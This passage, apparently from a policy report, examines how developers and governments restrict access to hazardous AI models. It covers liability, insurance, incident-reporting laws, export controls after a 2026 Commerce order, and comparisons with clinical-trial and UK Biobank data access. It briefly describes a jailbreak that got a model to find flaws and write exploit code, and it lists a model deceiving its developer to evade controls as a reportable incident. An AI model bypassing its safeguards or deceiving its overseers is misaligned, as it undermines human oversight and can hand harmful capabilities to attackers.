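The precaution costs $200,000 and prevents $750,000 of expected harm in every row, so it is always worth buying from society's point of view. The partner will buy it only if it has at least $13.3 million at stake ($200,000 divided by 0.015). Removing the cap would therefore lead a large bank to buy the precaution, but not a testing firm with $5 million.

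Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In a 1986 article of that name, Steven Shavell showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful or to buy liability insurance. In this example, the firm with $5 million treats a $50 million disaster as a $5 million one.

These figures also assume that every loss is traced to the partner. If victims could trace only one loss in five, even a fully liable bank would save an expected $150,000, and the precaution would no longer pay for itself. Deterrence therefore depends as much on good logs as on the size of the cap.

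Partners have other reasons to be careful. A testing firm that leaks an exploit may lose its clients and its access to the model, though a firm close to bankruptcy has less to fear from these losses.

#### What insurance could add

A developer could require partners to carry liability insurance. Suppose the firm with $5 million must buy $15 million of cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out and gives a discount for the precaution. The firm's expected yearly costs would be:

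| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100,000 | $225,000 |
| $15 million of cover | $400,000 | $300,000 |

The insured figures consist of the premium, the firm's remaining risk of losing its own $5 million and, in the second column, the $200,000 precaution. If insurance is mandatory, the firm pays less by taking the precaution. If it isn't, the firm would choose neither insurance nor the precaution, which costs it only $100,000. A voluntary scheme would therefore leave out the firms that most need insurance.

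Insurance gives a firm an extra reason to be careful only if careful firms get a discount on their premiums. To decide which firms qualify, the insurer would have to check laptops and logins itself or pay someone to do so. These checks would be a useful addition to programs that now rely heavily on attestations.

Neither OpenAI's cyber addendum nor Anthropic's agreement for firms that promote its products requires insurance. A partner's existing policy may not cover the indemnity, because liability policies often exclude obligations that a company has accepted only by contract, as well as its deliberate wrongdoing. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies in its market to exclude losses from certain state-backed attacks, which could matter if an intelligence service stole the key. Before signing, the bank should ask its insurer about the exact wording.

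### Does unlimited liability keep out small defenders?

OpenAI wants small organizations to use these models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, state and local governments, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register for access, training and technical help. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers them subsidized use. But if a nonprofit clinic has to accept the addendum, its board may reasonably decide that free credits aren't worth unlimited liability for anything done with a stolen key.

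Unlimited liability probably deters the wrong applicants. A clinic with a $5 million building could lose it and will read the contract carefully, while a shell company with no assets has nothing to lose by signing.

The case for removing the cap is strongest for large companies. They can afford the precautions, and a cap of one year's fees would be tiny compared with the harm someone could do with their credentials. It is also fair for a bank that lies on its application to pay for the consequences in full.

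A better contract would keep liability unlimited for deliberate misuse and false answers, and set a high fixed cap on liability for ordinary carelessness. In the example, a cap of $15 million would make the precaution worth $225,000 to a large partner, enough for it to make the same decision as under unlimited liability. The right cap depends on the precautions and losses involved, but an insurer can at least price a fixed sum.

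For the smallest defenders, such as clinics, the developer should bear most of the risk and rely on technical controls, for example by supplying hardware keys and enforcing short-lived tokens. The developer can spread occasional losses over many customers, which a clinic can't do. Bearing the risk would also give the developer a financial reason to make the controls work. However, a clinic with little at stake may become careless, so its access should stay at the lower tiers.

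### Reporting incidents to the authorities

Contracts mostly require partners to report problems to the developer. Laws in California, New York and the European Union also require the developer to report some incidents to the authorities. These laws focus on severe harm, so they often won't cover quiet, unauthorized use of a restricted model.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law as signed covers four kinds of incident:

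- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

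Nobody has reported that the group that used Mythos in April took the weights or hurt anyone, so the episode doesn't seem to fit any of the four. Even the $50 million attack on the hospital might not count if no patient suffered.

New York's RAISE Act came closer to covering such cases. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 counted unauthorized use of a frontier model as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that made it much more like California's law, so unauthorized use alone probably no longer counts. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

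Either state law could still change. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so developers need to check which duties are in force before relying on these definitions.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies that sign it can comply. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

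| Incident | Deadline after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The cybersecurity category is broader than anything in California's list. It could plausibly include Claude's intrusions into real companies during tests, at least those where Claude took live data or credentials. The April use of Mythos is a harder case because outsiders got into a vendor environment, but a regulator could reasonably conclude that building websites there wasn't serious enough to qualify.

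Confidential reports of near misses would be useful. If one developer discovers that outsiders can guess the address of a restricted model, a regulator could warn other developers before someone with worse intentions tries it. It would be sensible to require a report whenever a developer confirms that someone it hadn't approved used a model with relaxed safeguards. Requiring reports of every suspicion would give the regulator too many false alarms.

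The victim may not receive any of these reports. Data-breach laws may require notice if personal data leaked, but they might not cover a stolen exploit or a copied password for a company's server. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies check whether their contracts with model providers, evaluation vendors and sandbox platforms require notice when an incident in a vendor's environment reaches the company. The hospital has no contract with the developer that would let it demand such notice. The developer could instead promise in its program terms to notify any outsider it has good reason to think was harmed through a partner's access.

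## Export controls and government decisions about who may use a model

A government can override a developer's decision about who may use its model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. The department used export control law, which Congress designed mainly for goods, software and technical know-how that leave the country. Companies have followed that law for decades, so trusted-tester programs could also borrow controls from it.

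### How export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which mainly cover civilian items that also have military or intelligence uses. The State Department administers the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data.

Under the Commerce rules, four factors determine whether a company needs a license, which is government permission for a particular transaction. Suppose a US firm wants to sell software that delivers exploits and controls the infected machines.

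| What matters | What the firm checks | In this sale |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Whether the Commerce Control List covers the software | It does |
| Destination | Which restrictions apply to that country | Japan, which faces far fewer than China or Russia |
| End user | Whether the buyer is on a restricted list | A private testing firm that is on no list |
| End use | What the buyer will do with the software | Tests that the systems' owners have approved |

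This sale probably doesn't need an individual license, because an exception in force since 2022 covers exports of security software to most countries. The exception doesn't apply if the seller has reason to know that the buyer will use the software on systems without their owners' permission. AI developers make the same distinction when they approve red teams.

The control also applies after the sale. If the Japanese firm sends the software to a third country, that is a re-export and may need its own US license. Giving it to a different user inside Japan is an "in-country transfer", which may also need one.

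#### Exports that never leave the country

U.S. law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. That country is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, under the rule quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

Suppose a chip company in Texas employs an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa. If a colleague gives her controlled design documents, the company has exported them to India, even though she and the documents both stayed in Texas. Once she gets a green card, sharing the documents with her no longer counts as an export. ITAR is stricter about people on visas because it counts every citizenship a person has ever held.

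### What a compliant company does

1. Classification: the company works out which entry on the control list, if any, covers each product, document and piece of source code.
2. Screening: it compares customers and end users with government lists, such as the Entity List of organizations that need a license for many or all controlled US items. It repeats the check because the lists change.
3. Technology control plan: it writes down how it will keep controlled technology from people who have no license to see it. The plan typically names the projects each foreign employee may join, restricts the relevant folders and rooms, and gives visitors an escort and a route that avoids the lab.
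4. Red-flag checks: staff look for signs that a buyer's story is false. BIS's own examples include a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. Staff have to resolve the doubt before shipping, and they can't avoid it by not asking.
5. Records: the company keeps its export documents for five years, counted from the export or from any later re-export it knows about.
6. Voluntary disclosure: if it finds a violation, it can report itself to BIS and then has 180 days to complete its account. A prompt report usually lowers the penalty, and hiding a serious violation can raise it.

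Under the Export Control Reform Act, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of twice the transaction's value and $374,474, the figure Commerce set in January 2025. The government doesn't have to prove intent in a civil case. BIS can also bar a company from exporting at all.

These limits apply to each violation, so if every prompt from an unlicensed foreign user counted as a separate export, 1,000 prompts could bring civil penalties of about $374 million. BIS normally settles for far less than the maximum, but a company threatened with such penalties will probably shut a service down before disputing them.

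### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Until 2026, using software on someone else's server usually wasn't considered an export if the user received no technology or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this view in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and businesses have relied on them ever since. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the opinions remain on the BIS website. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS didn't already have it.

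The answer also depends on what the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three possibilities.

| What the government controls | Who feels it | How well existing law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Mostly the developer's own foreign staff, because the weights stay on its servers | Well, since the weights are the technology itself |
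| Dangerous outputs, such as a working exploit | Users who ask for them | Arguably, if an output is information someone needs to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any access to the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because remote use has traditionally fallen outside the rules |

The Commerce Department chose the broadest option in June. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that this stretches the law, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone isn't a release.

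Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Treating distillation differently seems hard to justify, since it is also a laborious way of copying.

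The output theory seems stronger for a trusted-tester program than for a public chatbot, because a red team using a model with relaxed safeguards may receive a finished exploit, and emailing that exploit abroad could already be an export. However, the June letter didn't mention outputs or identify the controlled items they might help someone build.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with staff in Canada, challenged the controls in court on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

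According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force since November 19 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This is a legally safer way to limit remote use than treating it as an export, because the license requirement applies to the chips, which are plainly exportable goods. The rule doesn't help restrict a user in Shanghai from prompting a model that runs on a developer's servers in Virginia.

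### What the government did in 2026

#### A voluntary review, then a compulsory order

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary process for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. The order expressly ruled out using this process to require licenses for new models.

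Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed a license requirement on Anthropic by letter. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, Anthropic needed a license to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. The company faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

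Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a license for a specific kind of transaction. BIS doesn't have to publish a rule or invite comments first. It had sent Nvidia such letters about chips for China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The provision Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to foreigners from every country.

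Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including partners whose testers were all American.

The cause was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called this a serious danger and complained that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

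The public evidence favors Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order (O'Brien). The government may have had evidence it couldn't publish, but Anthropic received only a verbal account of it.

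S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter. He said that an "is informed" letter didn't require such a review, and that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risk. An ordinary license application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well as Commerce. The letter, which cut off a product with hundreds of millions of users, therefore received less scrutiny within the government than a routine application would.

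#### What customers had to check

Customers could still be at risk even if their staff had stopped opening the Claude app. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a coding tool or sales platform might send requests to a restricted model in the background, sometimes because the software automatically switches to the newest version. If a foreign contractor uses that tool, the company may have unintentionally given the contractor access to the model.

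The firm advised mapping these indirect routes, finding out which foreign employees and contractors could use them, checking whether a vendor was still forwarding requests, and keeping records of when access stopped. Partners in any trusted-tester program would benefit from such a map because a bank, for example, can't revoke a contractor's access to a model if it doesn't know that its own software provides that access.

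Contracts were also poorly suited to the shutdown. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that it was longer than the outages for which customers usually get credits but shorter than the failures that might let them leave. The firm recommends terms for models withdrawn by government order that give customers notice first, then lower fees and help moving to another model, and finally a right to terminate. It also suggests that vendors promise to tell customers about any threatened export action. "Is informed" letters are private, so without that promise customers might learn of one only when the model stops working.

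#### How the models came back

On June 26, Lutnick let more than 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic no longer needed a license for organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees, according to the terms quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick had considered "diversion risks", the chance that the model would end up with the wrong people, and found the safeguards adequate.

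Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though Fable 5 has the stronger safeguards. This makes sense only if Commerce trusted the listed organizations more than it trusted Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce had also stopped treating nationality as decisive after two weeks, since a French engineer at a listed power company could use Mythos 5 while an American at an unlisted company couldn't.

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Commerce's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

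The withdrawal is conditional: Commerce may reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, whose exact terms aren't public. The letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic's customers have a little more protection because its commercial terms list the grounds for a suspension.

#### GPT-5.6 Sol and the trusted-partner list

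OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it began with a short list of approved customers. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress, which also cites an Axios report that the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight."

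In July 2026, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported that one person familiar with the plans expected future rollouts to need explicit government approval of each partner. It linked this to Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said its work with the companies was voluntary.

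Gold Eagle is probably not the means of control. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that participation is voluntary and that the clearinghouse doesn't change the executive order's separate process for reviewing models. But the White House's account is also incomplete, because Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's pathway. Developers that saw Anthropic lose two models for 18 days have good reason to accept an invitation, even though they can legally decline it.

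The government finished its review framework in August but didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the contents, citing people who had attended briefings. Only a limited number of staff would have access to a model during the 30-day review, in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. These precautions are sensible, since the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had warned that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers. The framework excludes open models and doesn't clearly define what makes a closed model state-of-the-art or a national security risk.

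It is also unclear how an organization becomes a "trusted partner." The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America, though outsiders were confused about the program. A hospital that wanted to join could find out what Anthropic requires for each of its tiers, but the government had published no criteria.

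It is unclear whether officials still approve the partners for every new model. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier together with the US government, so officials still have a formal role in at least one place. But Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on September 22, so a short customer list like the one for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't seem to have become a fixed step in every release.

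The one real advantage of keeping the list of approved users secret is that attackers can't use it to choose targets. That justifies hiding the names but not the criteria. Publishing the criteria would let applicants with weak security improve it and would make favoritism easier to challenge.

#### Foreign governments as testers

Allied governments may be the partners most affected by American control. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested many US models before their release. In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give AISI their new models until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Politico* report in which a senior official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. *White House wants US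 review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also describes a request for US review first, rather than a ban.

AISI's access continued in some form. On December 1, it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reports tests of the two OpenAI models with their safeguards off. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also covers a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so AISI had access to at least one important model before the public did. The September request therefore seems to have changed the order of testing, or perhaps delayed it, without ending it.

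Even a delay could make AISI's tests too late to influence a release, for example if American agencies use their full 30 days and the developer wants to launch on day 31. The agencies could avoid this by testing at the same time as AISI. Delaying the British tests doesn't improve the American review, although US officials may want to hear about a dangerous capability before any other government does.

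The August framework left open whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. In July, after the controls on Mythos 5 had ended, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still withholding the most powerful models from allies. European power grids often run the same software as American ones, so a flaw that European defenders can't look for with those models may remain in both.

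### Defense work in AWS GovCloud

Ordinary export control problems arise when a partner's own data is the controlled item. Suppose a defense contractor wants to use a model to check the software in a missile's guidance system. The code is technical data under ITAR. If a foreign engineer at the cloud company could read the code, the contractor might have exported it.

Encryption, the usual solution, doesn't work when a model reviews code, because someone has to decrypt the code on the server first. Since 2020, ITAR has generally not treated sending unclassified data abroad as an export if the data stays encrypted all the way from sender to recipient. Once the code is decrypted on the server, it matters who runs that server.

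On November 30, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available through Amazon Bedrock in AWS GovCloud (US), a separate set of Amazon data centers for government work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) describes GovCloud as the first region where approved customers can use Mythos with ITAR workloads. An Amazon executive quoted there said that US citizens operate the infrastructure. Security teams still apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

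For the missile contractor, the arrangement would involve three separate checks:

- Anthropic decides whether the security team may use the model with relaxed safeguards.
- Amazon keeps the work in a region with American operators.
- The contractor makes sure that its own users may see the missile code, which is what a technology control plan is for.

None of the checks replaces the others. Anthropic could approve an honest tester who isn't allowed to see the code because they are a foreign national without an export license. A US citizen who is allowed to see the code might have no legitimate reason to run attacks with the model. Checking the citizenship of Amazon's staff doesn't help if the contractor gives a foreign subcontractor a login.

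Nationality is a workable test for this purpose because the law requires it and few people have to be checked. Amazon can check its operators' passports when it hires them, whereas Anthropic would have had to check the passports of the whole public in 90 minutes.

A region for controlled data could be valuable to defenders, because without one they could not use the model to review military code. At Booz Allen, a large government contractor, one analyst used an earlier Mythos model to review eight production systems in twelve days. The company says the job would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

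### What trusted-tester programs can borrow

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, because inspectors track goods by serial number and software has none. This is a good objection to controls on downloadable weights, which anyone can copy. It is weaker for a hosted model, because the developer can refuse further requests, while a chip seller can't switch off a chip that is already abroad. For hosted models, the objection applies mainly to exploits and other outputs that have left the server.

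A re-transfer ban would therefore be most useful for outputs. A developer could let partners send an exploit to whoever maintains the flawed software and to organizations that need it to test a fix, and require permission before they share it with anyone else. In 2015, BIS proposed controls on intrusion software, and security researchers feared these would stop them from reporting flaws across borders. The international rules later gained exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents, and a program that adopts a re-transfer ban should include the same exemptions.

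End-use statements would also work well in trusted-tester programs. An exporter may ask a buyer to sign a description of who will use an item, where and for what. OpenAI's definition of approved use is much vaguer. A red team could instead list the systems it plans to test and who owns them, and update the list when it changes. Monitoring software could then compare requests with the list. The list would be less of a deterrent than an end-use statement is in export control, because lying to the government on a license application is a crime, while lying to a developer may only be a breach of contract.

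Screening takes little enough effort to run on every applicant and repeat every night, but it finds only organizations that the government has already listed. S&P Global reported in July that BIS had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. A front company formed in the spring of 2026 would have passed. Red-flag checks are more likely to catch such a company, for example if a three-person web design firm asks for help attacking power-grid controllers.

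The five-year record-keeping rule would fill a gap in current programs if developers applied it to records of access rather than to every prompt. Keeping every prompt for five years would create a huge store of exploits and confidential code. A record of who had access, on what dates, under which approval and on whose signature is small and much less sensitive. If a problem came to light after the conversations were gone, developers could still use the access records to find out whom to ask.

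Developers could reward partners for quickly reporting their own problems, following the model of voluntary disclosure in export controls. The US Bureau of Industry and Security publishes guidelines on how a company's own report affects its penalty, so lawyers can estimate the benefit before advising a client. Developers could publish a similar scale showing how much self-reporting reduces a suspension, though a partner that planned the misuse shouldn't get the reduction.

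Technology control plans may be the most useful practice to borrow from export controls. A plan would combine the separate attestations that Anthropic collects into one document, which would list the people, rooms, laptops and software with access to the model and name the person responsible for each. An auditor could use it to inspect the bank on site. It would also cover situations that the attestation forms don't mention, such as a client touring the security team's office while a working exploit is on a screen.

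#### Nationality as a measure of risk

There are some good reasons to restrict access by nationality. Some governments pressure their citizens abroad, often through relatives at home, and a passport is much easier to check than a person's loyalties. If a model could seriously help a foreign intelligence service, a government might reasonably want to keep citizens of that service's country from using it.

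The June directive covered everyone who wasn't an American citizen or lawful resident, so it treated a Canadian nurse and a Russian intelligence officer alike. It didn't cover Americans who sell access, lend a login or work for a foreign service. Anthropic's foreign researchers also lost access to the models whose safeguards worried the government, which threatened to exclude some of the people best able to fix the problem. Rozenshtein adds that a lasting rule like this would make it hard for American developers to hire the foreign talent they depend on.

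Companies that restrict their staff more than export rules require can break US immigration law, which limits discrimination by citizenship in hiring. Export rules generally require a license for certain people, not an all-American staff. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had placed unfair demands on non-citizen workers. A bank that responded to the June letter by removing every immigrant from its red team might have faced a similar case, particularly if some of them had green cards and the letter didn't apply to them.

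For most programs, a developer would learn more from asking who employs the tester, who controls the laptop and who can end the access than from asking the tester's nationality. If the concern is a particular foreign intelligence service, an individual review like the one for a security clearance is a better test than citizenship alone. Nationality should decide access only where the law requires it, as with the missile code in GovCloud, or where there is specific evidence about a country and the capability it wants.

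## How researchers get access to clinical trial data

Medical researchers who want data from someone else's clinical trial need approval from the organization that holds it. Each approval covers one project by one team, and the organization also tries to control what the team takes away. Export controls, by contrast, depend mostly on who a user is and where they are.

Published trial reports mostly contain averages. Patient-level data are the records behind them, with a row for each participant listing details such as age, diagnosis, dose and side effects. With these data, outsiders can check the original analysis or combine several trials to see, for example, whether a drug works less well in women over 75, who may be too few in any one trial. But removing names only partly protects participants. Someone who knows that a neighbor has a rare disease and joined a trial in a certain year might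 find the neighbor's row and read the rest of it. As with a leaked exploit, nobody can recall the records once they leak.

### One request from start to finish

Drug companies share trial data through several platforms, including ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR), Yale University's YODA Project, and the nonprofit Vivli. Vivli's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025) describes the platform as a "neutral broker" between the organizations that contribute data and the people who use the data.

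Suppose a university team wants to combine three trials of a heart drug. The details differ between platforms, but the request would go roughly like this:

1. The team writes a proposal with its research question, its methods and the names of its members. Vivli checks that the form is complete and that the team includes a qualified statistician.
2. The company that ran the trials checks whether it can supply the data.
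3. An independent panel reviews the proposal's scientific merit. CSDR's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025) sets a limit of 30 days.
4. The university signs an agreement. Under CSDR's *Data Sharing Agreement*, the team may use the data only for the agreed purpose, may not download them or pass them on, and may not try to identify participants. It must also tell the company if it replaces its lead researcher or statistician.
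5. The team works in a secure research environment, a remote workspace that has statistics software but doesn't let users freely copy files out. According to Vivli's *How to Access Data for Analysis and Publication Process*, only the lead researcher can start it.
6. When the team wants to take out its tables and charts, staff check that the files contain no patient-level data.
7. Access ends. On CSDR it lasts 12 months, and *Access to Data* allows companies to extend it for up to 24. The team has to publish within a year of finishing its analysis.

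The independent panel makes it harder for a company to turn away a critic who wants to re-examine its drug. However, some studies on Vivli do not go through all three reviews. Researchers can also sometimes use data outside the workspace, since Vivli allows downloads with permission and some companies, such as GSK, may send data directly to researchers they trust to keep it secure.

The platforms also exclude some purposes. The YODA Project rejects requests that serve litigation or commercial interests, according to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*.

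### How many requests succeed

Researchers had submitted 757 proposals through CSDR by April 2024:

| Outcome | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Panel approved, sometimes with conditions | 484 |
| Applicant withdrew or stopped replying | 151 |
| Panel rejected or advised the team to resubmit | 91 |
| Failed the initial check | 26 |
| Still under review | 5 |

The panel approved 84% of the proposals it decided. Applicants gave up on more proposals (151) than were turned down (117). Some of those applicants may have found better data elsewhere, but the paperwork probably discouraged others.

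The YODA Project is smaller. According to The Publication Plan's *Successes and challenges in data sharing* (2020), it had granted 117 requests by about 2020. That was roughly six years after Johnson & Johnson joined as its main source of trials, so it granted about 20 requests a year. By comparison, Anthropic admitted about 150 new partners to Project Glasswing in one announcement.

The platforms are more open about refusals than AI developers are. CSDR's *Review of Requests* promises rejected applicants a reason but doesn't offer an appeal. Vivli's *Reasons for Denial* names the company and the proposal for each refusal. Pfizer, for example, turned down a study of how to predict young people's response to antidepressants because it fell outside the company's sharing policy, and an independent panel can't help when a company's policy rules out a request.

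### The Five Safes

Many data holders sort their controls under the Five Safes, a set of headings that Britain's Office for National Statistics developed. The last column of the table applies each heading to a hazardous model.

| Heading | Question | Trial data | Hazardous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use? | A panel approves a written proposal | The partner lists the systems it will test, their owners and an end date |
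| Safe people | Will these users follow the rules? | Named researchers at a recognized institution | Named testers with separate logins |
| Safe settings | Does the workspace prevent misuse? | A remote workspace with no free downloads | The model stays on the developer's servers, and its agents run on a closed network |
| Safe data | How harmful is the material itself? | The data holder removes names and rare details | The developer relaxes only the safeguards the project needs |
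| Safe outputs | Could the results do harm? | Staff check files before export | Someone checks exploits before they leave |

"Safe data" is the weakest match. Researchers can answer most medical questions using a dataset without names, but a red team needs the same ability that makes the model dangerous. A developer can at least withhold unrelated abilities, as Anthropic does when it keeps its biology filters on for cybersecurity users.

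The headings also don't specify how strong each control must be. UK Biobank, a large British health study, long treated a contract with strict security terms as its "safe setting". For "safe outputs", it reviewed researchers' publications, which could appear years after a dishonest researcher had copied the data.

### UK Biobank records on a shopping site

UK Biobank is a cohort study, which follows a large group of people over many years instead of testing a treatment. It gives approved researchers health data on 500,000 volunteers, without their names. On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. A minister confirmed the incident nine days later in the UK government's *Oral statement to Parliament* (2026).

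Staff found more than 160 listings that might involve the study. Most offered statistical help or public summary figures, but three appeared to offer participants' records, according to the oversight committee report that UK Biobank (2026) published in June.

| Hospital linked to the listing | Explanation so far | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya | A postgraduate used a colleague's login | Banned; all its projects must close |
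| Beijing Chao-Yang, with China-Japan Union | None; a screenshot matched their project, but the dataset came from another one | Both banned, subject to the investigation |
| Tongji | A temporary employee used a registered researcher's account | Banned; its projects are closing |

These explanations come from the hospitals, and UK Biobank couldn't verify them independently. If they are right, someone UK Biobank had never vetted used an approved person's account in two of the three leaks. UK Biobank believes nobody bought data through the listings, although its contractor obtained one dataset as evidence.

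The sellers also got around a technical block. In 2024, UK Biobank moved most research onto an online platform and marked its original data files as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download their own results, which journals require, and nobody checked what those files contained. UK Biobank believes the sellers altered the records before exporting them, which would have made the files look like results.

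UK Biobank could trace the records because it can match the coded participant numbers in a dataset, or even in a screenshot, to the project that received them. But it needed the anonymous tip to start looking, because its own monitoring had missed the listings.

At the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on April 23. It notified 28,582 researchers, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the listings. Rory Collins, the study's chief executive, planned a phased reopening from September, at first without any downloads of results (*UKB-RAP*, 2026). On October 22, he announced that an outside security firm had approved the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for permission from the government and the bodies that control health data (Caixin, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查*, 2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites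 researchers to a session on December 16 about the staged reopening. Because the platform lacked an output check, honest researchers lost at least six months of access.

Closing the platform did not remove the copies that institutions had already downloaded. Before 2024, contracts allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data, and about 700 of them have failed to confirm that they deleted it. Some researchers have also accidentally published participants' data along with their code. UK Biobank has a contractual right to audit deletion, but only now plans to use it systematically.

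Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes from the case that reviewing researchers before access isn't enough and oversight has to continue afterwards. The evidence supports this, since UK Biobank had vetted the institutions and registered researchers, and its annual compliance reports asked each institution to confirm that only registered people had access.

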